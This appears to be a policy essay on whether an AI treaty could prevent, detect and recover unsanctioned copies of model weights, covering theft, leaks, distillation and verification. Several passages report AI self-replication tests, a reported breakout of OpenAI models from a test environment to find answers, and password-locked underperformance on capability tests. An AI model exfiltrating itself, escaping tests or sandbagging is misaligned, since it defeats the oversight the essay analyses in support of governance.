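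The laboratory work is a real obstacle. Evans's group had long experience with this family of viruses and used a second, live virus to produce infectious virus from the assembled DNA. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained scientists among its members, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and apparently hurt nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. Pathogens are easier to copy than to use, whereas much of the know-how needed to run an AI model is software, which is also easy to copy.

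### Software under export controls and in the hands of thieves

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and officials wanted American intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign communications. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

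PGP's supporters also found a legal way around the rules, which did not apply to printed books. They printed thousands of pages of the program's source code and sent the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned the text and turned it back into software. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

The export rules led American firms to sell foreign customers browsers with deliberately weakened encryption for years, since a business that is easy to find and has revenue to lose can hardly ignore the licensing office. The rules slowed the spread of strong encryption in mass-market products but could not keep it from anyone determined to get it.

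Zimmermann's encryption program resembles an open-weight model more closely than a stolen one. He meant people to have it, the mathematics behind it was already public, and any home computer could run it. A closed frontier model is secret and too big to distribute in print. At 3,000 characters a page, Mistral Large 4 would fill about 350 million pages. The failure of the 1990s encryption controls is therefore good evidence that a treaty could not recall published weights, but little evidence about whether a developer can keep weights from getting out.

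EternalBlue is a better guide to that, because its owner wanted to keep it secret. It is an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it to target a flaw in how Windows shares files. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it, and no one has publicly established how the group obtained it.

Four weeks later, attackers whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The NotPetya attack that June, which Western governments attributed to Russia, used the same exploit. Within eleven weeks, a tool from the NSA, one of the world's most secretive agencies,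 had passed to two of its adversaries, and the agency had no way to recall it.

Microsoft, however, had released a patch for the flaw a month before the leak. The patch protected computers against EternalBlue, and as more people installed it, the exploit lost most of its value, although anyone can still download it. Patching works without finding the copies. It works less well against an AI model, which can look for new weaknesses after its victims have patched the old ones, so defenders would have to keep patching for as long as the model was useful.

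### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People who want an international agency for AI often take the IAEA as their model. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) name Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples, but argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the comparison is misleading. They describe nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but people already smuggle them, and the few firms that dominate production will not dominate it forever. Finished models are software, which companies have commercial reasons to spread widely.

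They also argue that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while an AI system is useful in proportion to how good it is. They would rather build on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Baker defends learning from the nuclear case, but for a narrower purpose. He considers only rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips, and asks whether verifying compliance would be harder than it was for nuclear treaties. States fear that inspectors will steal secrets, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to disclose where their nuclear missiles were based. Inspections cost money, but the IAEA's verification budget was only about $150 million in 2022. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems could be made no harder than those that nuclear negotiators managed. Developers would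 first have to find ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and states would have to start with a limited system and expand it, as the IAEA did when it moved on from research reactors.

The two sides disagree about chips, but they disagree less about copying than their papers' titles suggest. Baker's argument relies on counting hardware and offers no way of counting copies of a model's weights. Klyman and Piliero accept a version of both arguments. They see an important similarity between bombs and large models, since both need finite physical inputs, but think that preventing the spread of a finished model will be "next to impossible". They recommend restricting what states do with AI, much as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted how American and Soviet warships behaved without limiting the ships themselves.

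Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI's value is a matter of degree weakens the worry about copying. If a model is worth only as much as its lead over others, a treaty could survive the theft of last year's model. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept unproven. That possible exception matters more than the general point for MIRI's draft treaty, which is meant to prevent superintelligence.

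### Which technologies lend themselves to arms control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a more general explanation of why some weapons end up under treaties. It compares 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration matters because inspecting a widely used technology exposes many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

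Technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish need close inspection, but close inspection is dangerous when a technology is widely integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two problems a "dead zone", and they place cyber weapons, modern drones and modern biotechnology in it. States have considered limits on cyber weapons and drones but haven't agreed on any. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

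Civil and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe show that the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the line between civil and military programmes was never as sharp as Klyman and Piliero describe. States still accepted intrusive inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little else there. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging case. The chemical industry is everywhere, but chemical weapons had only a narrow role in most armies, and states agreed to thorough inspections once the industry had secured protection for its trade secrets.

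Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and foresee "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control it. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) of OpenAI applies their scales to large general-purpose models and gets a slightly less bleak result. He agrees that such models are highly integrated and that military and civilian uses are generally hard to distinguish, but finds that this varies between stages of development. He thinks computing power is the input that offers the best chance of telling military from civilian work.

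The forecast is open to doubt. Vaynman and Volpe left out of their data any technology that only supports or improves weapons, such as electricity or microprocessors, and AI arguably belongs with those as much as with drones. Their scale of distinguishability also assumes a treaty that forbids military uses and permits civilian ones. A treaty that banned a class of system outright wouldn't need to distinguish military from civilian users, but inspectors would still have to check whether the system was present, which would mean entering data centres full of other people's secrets. Neither the distinguishability scale nor the integration scale measures how easily a technology can be copied, except that low cost counts towards integration. Their pessimism about AI therefore hardly depends on the worry about copying, which would be an additional problem.

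### Is AI easier to reproduce than anything before it?

The table sets the answers to the four questions side by side.

| | Scarce material? | Detectable production? | Is the next one cheap? | Can anyone recover or destroy it for good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, fissile material | Usually, though inspectors have missed secret plants | No, each bomb needs more material | Yes, by removing or diluting the material |
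| Pathogens | No, once someone has a sample | Seldom, since the plants look civilian | Yes, with a suitable laboratory | Known stocks only, and laboratories can rebuild some viruses |
| Encryption software | No | No | Yes | No |
| Exploits | No | No | Yes | No, but repairs to the target make them useless |
| Trained AI models | Chips, for training and running but not for storing | Large training runs, but hardly the copying | Yes | Not once published; doubtful for a few stolen copies |

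Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wrote that an AGI would be much easier to reproduce than other disruptive technologies. They are plainly right about nuclear weapons, because a state that has built one bomb must produce more plutonium to build another, whereas someone with a copy of a model can duplicate it in an hour or so.

The claim that advanced AI is easier to copy than earlier dangerous technologies is weak when the comparison is with pathogens and exploits. The exploit EternalBlue is a tiny file that runs on an ordinary laptop, and the programs built on it spread from machine to machine by themselves. Bacteria need only a vessel and some food to multiply. A frontier model takes up about a terabyte and cannot run without a server full of expensive chips, so it is one of the harder technologies in the table to reproduce in working form.

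AI is more unusual in how widely useful a copy is. A software exploit works against particular systems until someone patches the flaw. A contagious germ can infect the side that releases it, which is one reason most armies did without such weapons even though nobody could verify the treaty against them. A capable model would be useful to nearly any government or company, for peaceful work as well as for attacks, and many more of them would therefore be tempted to keep a copy.

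Premise 2 therefore needs correcting. Some earlier agreements did cover things that people could copy cheaply and hide. But they offer treaty drafters little encouragement, because the main example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which one of its founding parties violated for almost twenty years. The controls that achieved something mostly applied to things around the copies, not the copies themselves: the growth medium in Iraq, the companies that sold encryption, and the computers that Microsoft repaired.

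## What counts as an unsanctioned copy

Premise 3 of the argument is that unsanctioned copies will arise unless special measures prevent them. The evidence is much stronger for some routes than for others. People have leaked weights that a developer entrusted to them, and developers publish weights every month. But nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model, and the evidence that AI systems can copy themselves comes from tests. A treaty would also have to define what a copy is, because anyone who obtains a model can alter it, and many do.

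### Theft by outsiders and insiders

An outsider who steals model weights by breaking into a developer's computers, or an insider who steals them by misusing their access, would be breaking national law, but only a state can break a treaty. Under international law, a state generally answers for private people only if they act on its instructions or under its control. MIRI's draft treaty narrows this gap by requiring each party to stop anyone within its jurisdiction from working towards superintelligence. If a treaty also required parties to prevent the theft of weights, one theft could put two states in breach. The thief's state would be in breach if it ordered the theft or made no serious attempt to prevent it, and the developer's state would be in breach if it had promised to keep the weights secure.

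Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). No confirmed case seems to have emerged by late October 2026 either. The closest cases are two American prosecutions of employees.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied many confidential documents in 2022 and 2023. The trade secrets in his case concerned the chips and software Google uses to train and run its models, not model weights. A jury found him guilty early in 2026, and in August a judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took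 weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Both cases concern knowledge of how to build AI, which may help a competitor a lot but does not give it a finished model.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only limited evidence that none has happened. Copying leaves the developer's own files in place, so the developer may not notice, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. If each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), while twenty would almost certainly produce at least one public case. On that assumption, theft is unlikely to be common, but two or three cases could have gone unreported.

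### Using a model without copying it

News reports sometimes describe unauthorised use of a model as a leak. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few people in a private online forum gained access the same day. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* explains that they used the credentials of a member who was an Anthropic contractor and information from a data leak at another company. They reportedly built simple websites with the model and did not use it for attacks.

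*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment. Despite the headline, the reported access involved people sending requests to the model, not taking its weights. Anthropic could end this access by cancelling credentials, but that would not disable a copy of the weights. A treaty might well forbid unauthorised use, but would need to treat it as a separate breach from copying, with its own remedy.

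The incident is still relevant to Premise 3. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access to Mythos, so somebody was bound to let outsiders in. The same reasoning applies to weights, though normally far fewer people have access to the weights than to the service. Lindner also said that China must already have gained access, but he was guessing.

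Some uses of AI models that worry governments are legal. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, notes that OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American export rules do not restrict these subsidiaries. A customer who buys a service does not receive a copy of the model, but does receive its outputs, which can be used to train another model.

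### Leaks by people who may hold the weights

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody, presumably one of the approved researchers, posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The four models had 118 billion parameters in total, or about 236 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Meta sent takedown notices, but the files were already on a file-sharing network where everyone who downloads a file also shares pieces of it with others. Within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop.

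Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a strong model to Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner identify it.

In such cases the recipient breaks an agreement with the developer. Whether a state would also be in breach depends on what it had promised to do about recipients, such as vetting them or inspecting their computers. The LLaMA leak is the best single piece of evidence for Premise 3 because it happened so quickly. But Meta had given the weights to many outsiders with few safeguards, and the models were too weak for a leaker to fear doing much harm. If a treaty let a dozen cleared laboratories hold a model, there would be fewer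 recipients, and the risk of a leak from each should be lower.

### Publication by the developer

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the downloads are unsanctioned copies only if a treaty forbids them, and no treaty currently does. If one did, the publisher's home state would be in breach for allowing publication. A government can stop publication more easily than theft, because the publisher is usually a known company that acts openly. It has no such power over a publisher in a country that has not joined the treaty.

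Drafters would also have to decide what to do about models that were already public. If the treaty limited possession, everyone who already had a forbidden model on a disk would hold an unsanctioned copy from the day the treaty took effect. Exempting older models would avoid this, but it would give developers a reason to publish as much as possible during the negotiations.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed models. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro do about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. For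 most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI measured only cyber tasks, so the lag may be different for other work.

Such a lag is a form of adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available. Defenders can use it to prepare, for instance by finding and fixing software weaknesses before many attackers have a model that can find them.

Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* quotes both sides of the dispute over whether developers should keep publishing model weights. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that publishing frontier weights poses too great a risk to national security without a major advance in safety. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, replies that a world relying on a single model would be more vulnerable, since everyone would share its weaknesses. Huang has an interest in the answer because he sells chips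 to people who run open models, but his argument does not depend on that interest. Under a treaty that banned publication, there would be less variety among models, and outside researchers would lose the chance to examine the weights.

### A state that keeps or diverts a copy

A state could keep a copy of a model it had agreed to delete, or divert a copy from an approved site to a secret one. The state itself would be in breach, so no one would need to show that it controlled a private offender. No such treaty exists, so there are no recorded cases.

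A government could probably obtain a private developer's weights without stealing them, and the developer might have a legal duty not to disclose it. The Atlantic Council reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with a directive from the US Department of Commerce, which lifted the restrictions by 1 July. The directive did not include a request for the weights, but it shows how much influence a government can have over a developer.

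States can also break such a rule by accident, because data centres make backups automatically and staff may forget an old one, as happened with the smallpox vials in Maryland. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent. Years after joining it, Albania discovered about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in communist-era bunkers, declared the find and destroyed the stock under international supervision. An AI treaty could likewise treat a copy that a state finds and reports differently from one that inspectors find first. However, a state about to be caught cheating could report a hidden copy and claim that staff had forgotten it.

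### A system that copies itself

An AI system self-replicates when it copies itself to another machine and starts the copy there. The system could not breach the treaty, because it is not a party to it. The state where its operator worked would be responsible, if that state had promised to prevent self-replication.

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two AI systems could already copy themselves. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. They gave each model software for running commands on a computer and told it to make a working copy of itself on the same machine. The Llama model succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen model in nine. In a follow-up in March 2025, the group reported success for 11 of 32 systems, some with as few as 14 billion parameters.

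Critics objected that the claim went far beyond the test. The weights were unprotected on the machine, the researchers had told the model to copy them, and a short script written by a human could have done the same job. No model had to break through security or pay for new computers. In some trials the models overcame unexpected errors without help, which a simple script would not do. This is evidence that they could operate a computer, but we can infer little from it about whether they could escape.

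In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a harder test that divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining money and compute, getting the model's weights out, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. AISI tested five leading models on its 86 tasks, which are grouped into 20 families. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each.

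These scores are generous to the model, because they give the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the score is

1 − (1 − *p*)^10

A score of 50% then requires a *p* of only about 7%. The models did well at renting machines from cloud companies and copying weights from lightly protected systems. They had trouble passing banks' and cloud companies' identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

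In a December 2025 report on trends, AISI said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. This is still far from a 60% chance of escape, because the tests cover each stage separately, use stand-ins for some real services, and include no defenders. A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage. With four stages and a 60% chance at each, a single attempt would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A system that could try again would do better, unless the first failure alerted someone.

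The copy would also need chips to run on. A large model would have to move its files without anyone noticing, then rent a server or hijack one. Smaller models could run on fewer chips, but they are generally less capable of carrying out the other steps.

AISI's tests also measure whether a model can do something when told to, not whether it would choose to. The results predate the models of 2026, including the OpenAI models that, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, broke out of a test environment that July to look for test answers. Models have clearly become better at breaking into computers since 2025, so AISI's older results are a poor guide to what the newest ones could do. For now, people copying weights is a much better documented problem than models copying themselves.

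### When a changed model is still the same system

Laws on AI usually define what an AI system is without saying when two systems are the same. The European Union's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the Act for assuming that regulators can draw a clear boundary around a system when it goes into use, even if the system acts on its own and adapts. Copying poses another problem for this assumption, because an original and its altered copy both fit the Act's definition, which doesn't specify whether they are one system or two.

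A treaty could avoid this vagueness by listing the fingerprints of the models it restricts. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that a standard program calculates from a file. One common kind has 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 values, so two different files will practically never have the same fingerprint. An inspector could compare the fingerprints of files on a disk with those on the treaty's list, without needing to see the restricted weights.

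This works almost exclusively for identical files, because the program is designed so that the smallest change to a file produces a completely different fingerprint. Changing one of Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion weights by a tiny amount would leave the model's behavior the same, but the fingerprint would no longer match. Saving the same weights in another file format would also change the fingerprint.

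Compression rounds nearly every weight, so a compressed file does not match the original. It is a near-copy, meaning a non-identical model that has much of the original's ability because it was derived from it. The leaked Mistral model was one. A treaty that did not cover compressed versions would be close to useless, since people routinely compress models.

An inspector who has both sets of weights can compare the numbers directly. One standard measure treats the weights as two long lists, *a* and *b*, and calculates

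similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for their overall size. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Rounding to 4 bits typically moves the weights by less than a tenth of their usual size, which would leave the similarity above 0.99. A cheat can lower the score by rearranging the network's internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the network's outputs. Inspectors would then have to look for patterns that survive rearrangement. They would also need access to the original weights, which the owner may not want to give them.

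Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new material, for example to make it better at law or to remove its refusals. A light fine-tune changes the weights only slightly, so comparing them with the original weights would still reveal where they came from. Sometimes the changes are stored in a small separate file and the original weights remain untouched, so even the fingerprint matches. It is difficult to decide when a fine-tuned model should stop counting as a copy, because it has less and less in common with the original as training continues, and there is no natural point at which it becomes a different model.

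The European Commission chose such a point in its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act. As a rough rule, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. This may be a reasonable way to decide who has to carry out the Act's duties, but in a treaty it would be a loophole. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run cost $16 million, as estimated earlier, a thief could turn a stolen copy into a legally new model for a little over $5 million, and would probably improve it in the process.

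Merging combines models by averaging their weights. In the simplest version each new weight is

α × (weight in model A) + (1 − α) × (weight in model B)

where α is the share taken from model A. Suppose A is a restricted model and B is a permitted one. A treaty could say that any share of A makes the result a copy, but then a merge with 1% of A, which might have none of its dangerous abilities, would be illegal. A higher threshold invites people to stay just below it. Merging also tends to work well only when both models descend from a common ancestor, so A and B already have similar weights. A comparison might then flag B itself, along with every other harmless descendant of the same open-weight model.

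### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

In distillation, a new model learns only from the answers of another model, called the teacher, so the two have no common weights to compare. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University paid less than $500 to generate 52,000 worked examples with an OpenAI model. They then spent less than $100 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on those examples and called the result Alpaca. Because it started from LLaMA's weights, Alpaca was a near-copy of LLaMA, but it had also picked up some of the style and skill of the OpenAI model, whose weights the researchers never had.

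The question became diplomatic in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He alleged that, to avoid detection, the company had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of accessing American models. NDTV published the allegation in full and noted that Moonshot had not responded.

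Some public evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude in some way. People circulated a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also reports Anthropic's earlier claim, made in February, that Moonshot had used fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. A model that calls itself Claude has almost certainly seen text that Claude wrote. But such text is all over the internet, so K3's use of the name doesn't establish that Moonshot collected the text through fake accounts or that the text came from Fable.

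Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, before Fable had been available long enough to be copied. Nobody has confirmed this, and it would not rule out copying, since a developer can add a teacher model's answers in the last weeks of training.

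In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation in a joint advisory that named Moonshot and five other Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the advisory, which alleges that Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, OpenAI's model family, for its Kimi models since mid-2025. The allegation covers the whole Kimi family and does not show that K3 in particular learned from Fable. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development of AI.

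Even if everything in the advisory is true, Transformer says that nobody knows how much of K3's ability came from distilling American models and how much from the work of Moonshot's own engineers. This is hard to judge because distilled text is probably a tiny part of such a model's training data but may matter far more than its size suggests. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 3.4 million exchanges would total roughly 6.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, about 5,000 times as many. But developers use distilled text late in training to teach the skills that are hardest to learn from ordinary text, such as working through a long problem.

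K3 would probably not count as a copy of Fable under any workable definition. A rule that treated any use of another model's answers as copying would cover much of the industry, including developers who unintentionally collect such text from the internet. Kratsios accepts ordinary distillation to make smaller and cheaper models and objects only to doing it covertly and on a large scale. An inspector could not determine from K3's weights whether its developer had done this.

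State responsibility is just as uncertain. According to CyberScoop, the advisory treats the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. But its wording on the government's role is cautious. The Next Web quotes it as saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness would not normally make a company's conduct attributable to the state, but it could put the state in breach of a treaty that required it to prevent distillation.

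A treaty that allows a restricted model to serve the public has to accept some risk of distillation, since every customer receives outputs. Developers can look for suspicious accounts and block them. But Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, as the Atlantic Council reports, and that averages fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy customer. Kratsios has argued that companies which depend on distillation may fall behind as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection would only stop further distillation, though, and a model would keep what it had already learned. Moonshot also publishes its weights, so if the American allegation is right, anyone can download some of a closed model's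 ability, although nobody stole the closed model's own files.

### Testing for ability and tracing descent

The last case is a rebuild, in which a thief steals the training program and the recipe for the data but not the weights, then trains a model from scratch. Training begins from random numbers, so the new weights would have nothing obvious in common with the old ones, even if the two models were equally capable. The documents in the Ding case could have helped with part of such a project. The thief would still have to pay for a full training run, which makes a rebuild much slower and easier to notice than a copy. A treaty that already limits large training runs would cover a rebuild without needing to call it a copy.

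If inspectors can't reliably identify a copy by its fingerprints or weights, they could test what the model can do. Any model that reached a certain score on, say, a set of cyberattack tasks would fall under the treaty, whatever its files looked like. The table compares this method with the other two and includes the case of a model developed without using the restricted one.

| Model under inspection | Fingerprint | Comparison of weights | Test of ability |
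|---|---|---|---|
| Identical file | Match | Match | Match |
| Compressed version | No match | Match | Match, unless compression has damaged it |
| Fine-tuned version | No match, unless the changes sit in a separate file | Match, unless the further training was very long | Usually a match |
| Merged model | No match | Often a match, but harmless relatives may match too | Depends on the mixture |
| Distilled model | No match | No match | Match if it learned enough |
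| Rebuild from stolen code | No match | No match | Match if the rebuild succeeded |
| Independent invention | No match | No match | Match |

The test of ability can catch all six kinds of derived model, but it also catches models developed independently. For example, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro score within two points of one another on the Intelligence Index. Yet Z.AI and Moonshot, which make the first two, are among the companies that the American agencies accuse of distillation, and Xiaomi, which makes MiMo, is not.

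A test can also miss a dangerous model. The holder could train the model to perform badly on the test unless the user enters a password, or could withhold the tools that make it effective. A compressed copy might score just below the limit, then exceed it a month later when someone writes better software for running it.

Intellectual property law has faced a similar choice. Someone who independently writes the same tune as a copyrighted one has not infringed, because copyright forbids copying. A patent forbids anyone else from using the invention, even someone who invented it independently. A treaty that relied on ability would work like a patent. This suits an agreement such as MIRI's, which is meant to prevent superintelligence no matter who develops it, but it suits a joint project less well. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted the world's only AGI to belong to every country. A second AGI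 would defeat that aim however it came about, but a state that had built one itself would not have stolen anything. The parties would presumably want to respond differently to a broken promise not to copy than to a rival's independent discovery.

To tell these apart, the parties would need evidence of where a model came from. Courts in copyright cases often infer copying when the accused had access to the original and the works are suspiciously similar. The same reasoning fits Kimi K3 fairly well, since the alleged accounts would be evidence of access and the answers in Claude's name would be evidence of similarity. This evidence would support a serious suspicion, but probably not sanctions against a major power that denied the allegations.

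A treaty could instead require whoever holds a powerful model to show how they made it. A developer normally has saved versions of the weights from its training runs, along with records of the data and chips it used. Someone with a stolen file would have to forge all of these, and inspectors could check a sample by repeating short stretches of the training. Records would help less against distillation, because a distiller did train the model and most of its records would be genuine. Inspectors would have to find out where a small part of the training text came from, and the distiller could have bought that text from a supplier that did not ask about its origin.

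## Why copies are hard to find, count and take back

Fingerprints, weight comparisons and ability tests help only once an inspector has a model to examine. Premise 4 of the argument is that nobody can reliably find an unsanctioned copy or take it back. This is almost entirely true of stored copies, but for running copies it depends mostly on how many chips the holder uses.

### What a copy leaves to find

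A stored copy gives inspectors very little to look for, because an unplugged disk looks the same whether it holds a frontier model or ordinary files. If the holder has encrypted the model, even an inspector who reads the right disk will see only random-looking data.

The transfer may leave a trace. Sending Mistral Large 4 over a 10 Gbit/s connection uses about 1% of one day's capacity. A thief who spreads the transfer over a month uses about 0.03% of the month's capacity, which hardly stands out among backups and customer traffic. Developers can watch for such transfers, but that mainly helps them against thieves. A government hiding a copy from its treaty partners may control the network records as well as the files. An employee who walks out with a copy on a portable drive leaves no network record.

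A running copy needs chips, and chips use electricity and give off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a hidden data centre must be to escape recognition. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a common Nvidia chip from 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Just 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so seeing one on such a small building in satellite images gives an analyst reason to be suspicious. Smaller sites use ordinary cooling equipment or none that anyone would notice.

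The table also lists the number of copies of Mistral Large 4 that each site could run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 610-gigabyte version needs eight H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Copies it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High-voltage lines and a very large cooling plant | 12,500 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 1,250 |
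| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 125 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling | 12 |
| 8 | 0.01 MW | Nothing | 1 |

The smallest site that satellites can reliably pick out could therefore run more than a thousand copies. Electricity records stop being useful below about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough for inspectors to visit. A site that draws 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of ordinary business customers, and an eight-chip server uses about as much power as an electric car charging at home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls clusters of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable".

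Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and if someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide a very large cluster under the sea, but only with great difficulty. Disguising the cluster as an ordinary industrial building would be easier, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention, and a single server would need no disguise at all.

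Network traffic reveals even less. A private copy of Mistral Large 4 would be as cheap as Mistral's own service at 230 million tokens a day, which is roughly a gigabyte of text, less than a household uses to stream a film. Encryption hides the content, and someone sitting next to the server can use the copy without sending anything over the internet.

### Counting without a starting inventory

Nuclear inspectors compare what they find with a starting inventory. Establishing one for chips might be possible, because a few factories make them all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect that further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. Purchase records help with this, and *An International Agreement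 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, points out that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some stage.

Nobody has a total count of the copies of a model. A large developer may have thousands running on an ordinary day, starting and stopping them as demand changes, and it also has backups. All of these may be authorised, but the only list of them is a log written by the developer's own software. Anyone who made a private copy before the treaty took effect would have had no reason to record it.

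South Africa's nuclear programme shows how inspectors can manage without a trustworthy inventory when physical limits cap how much material could have been produced. The country dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then went through years of operating records from its enrichment plant, worked out how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. No such limit applies to copies of an AI model, so even perfect records of a model's training would not show how many times someone had copied it.

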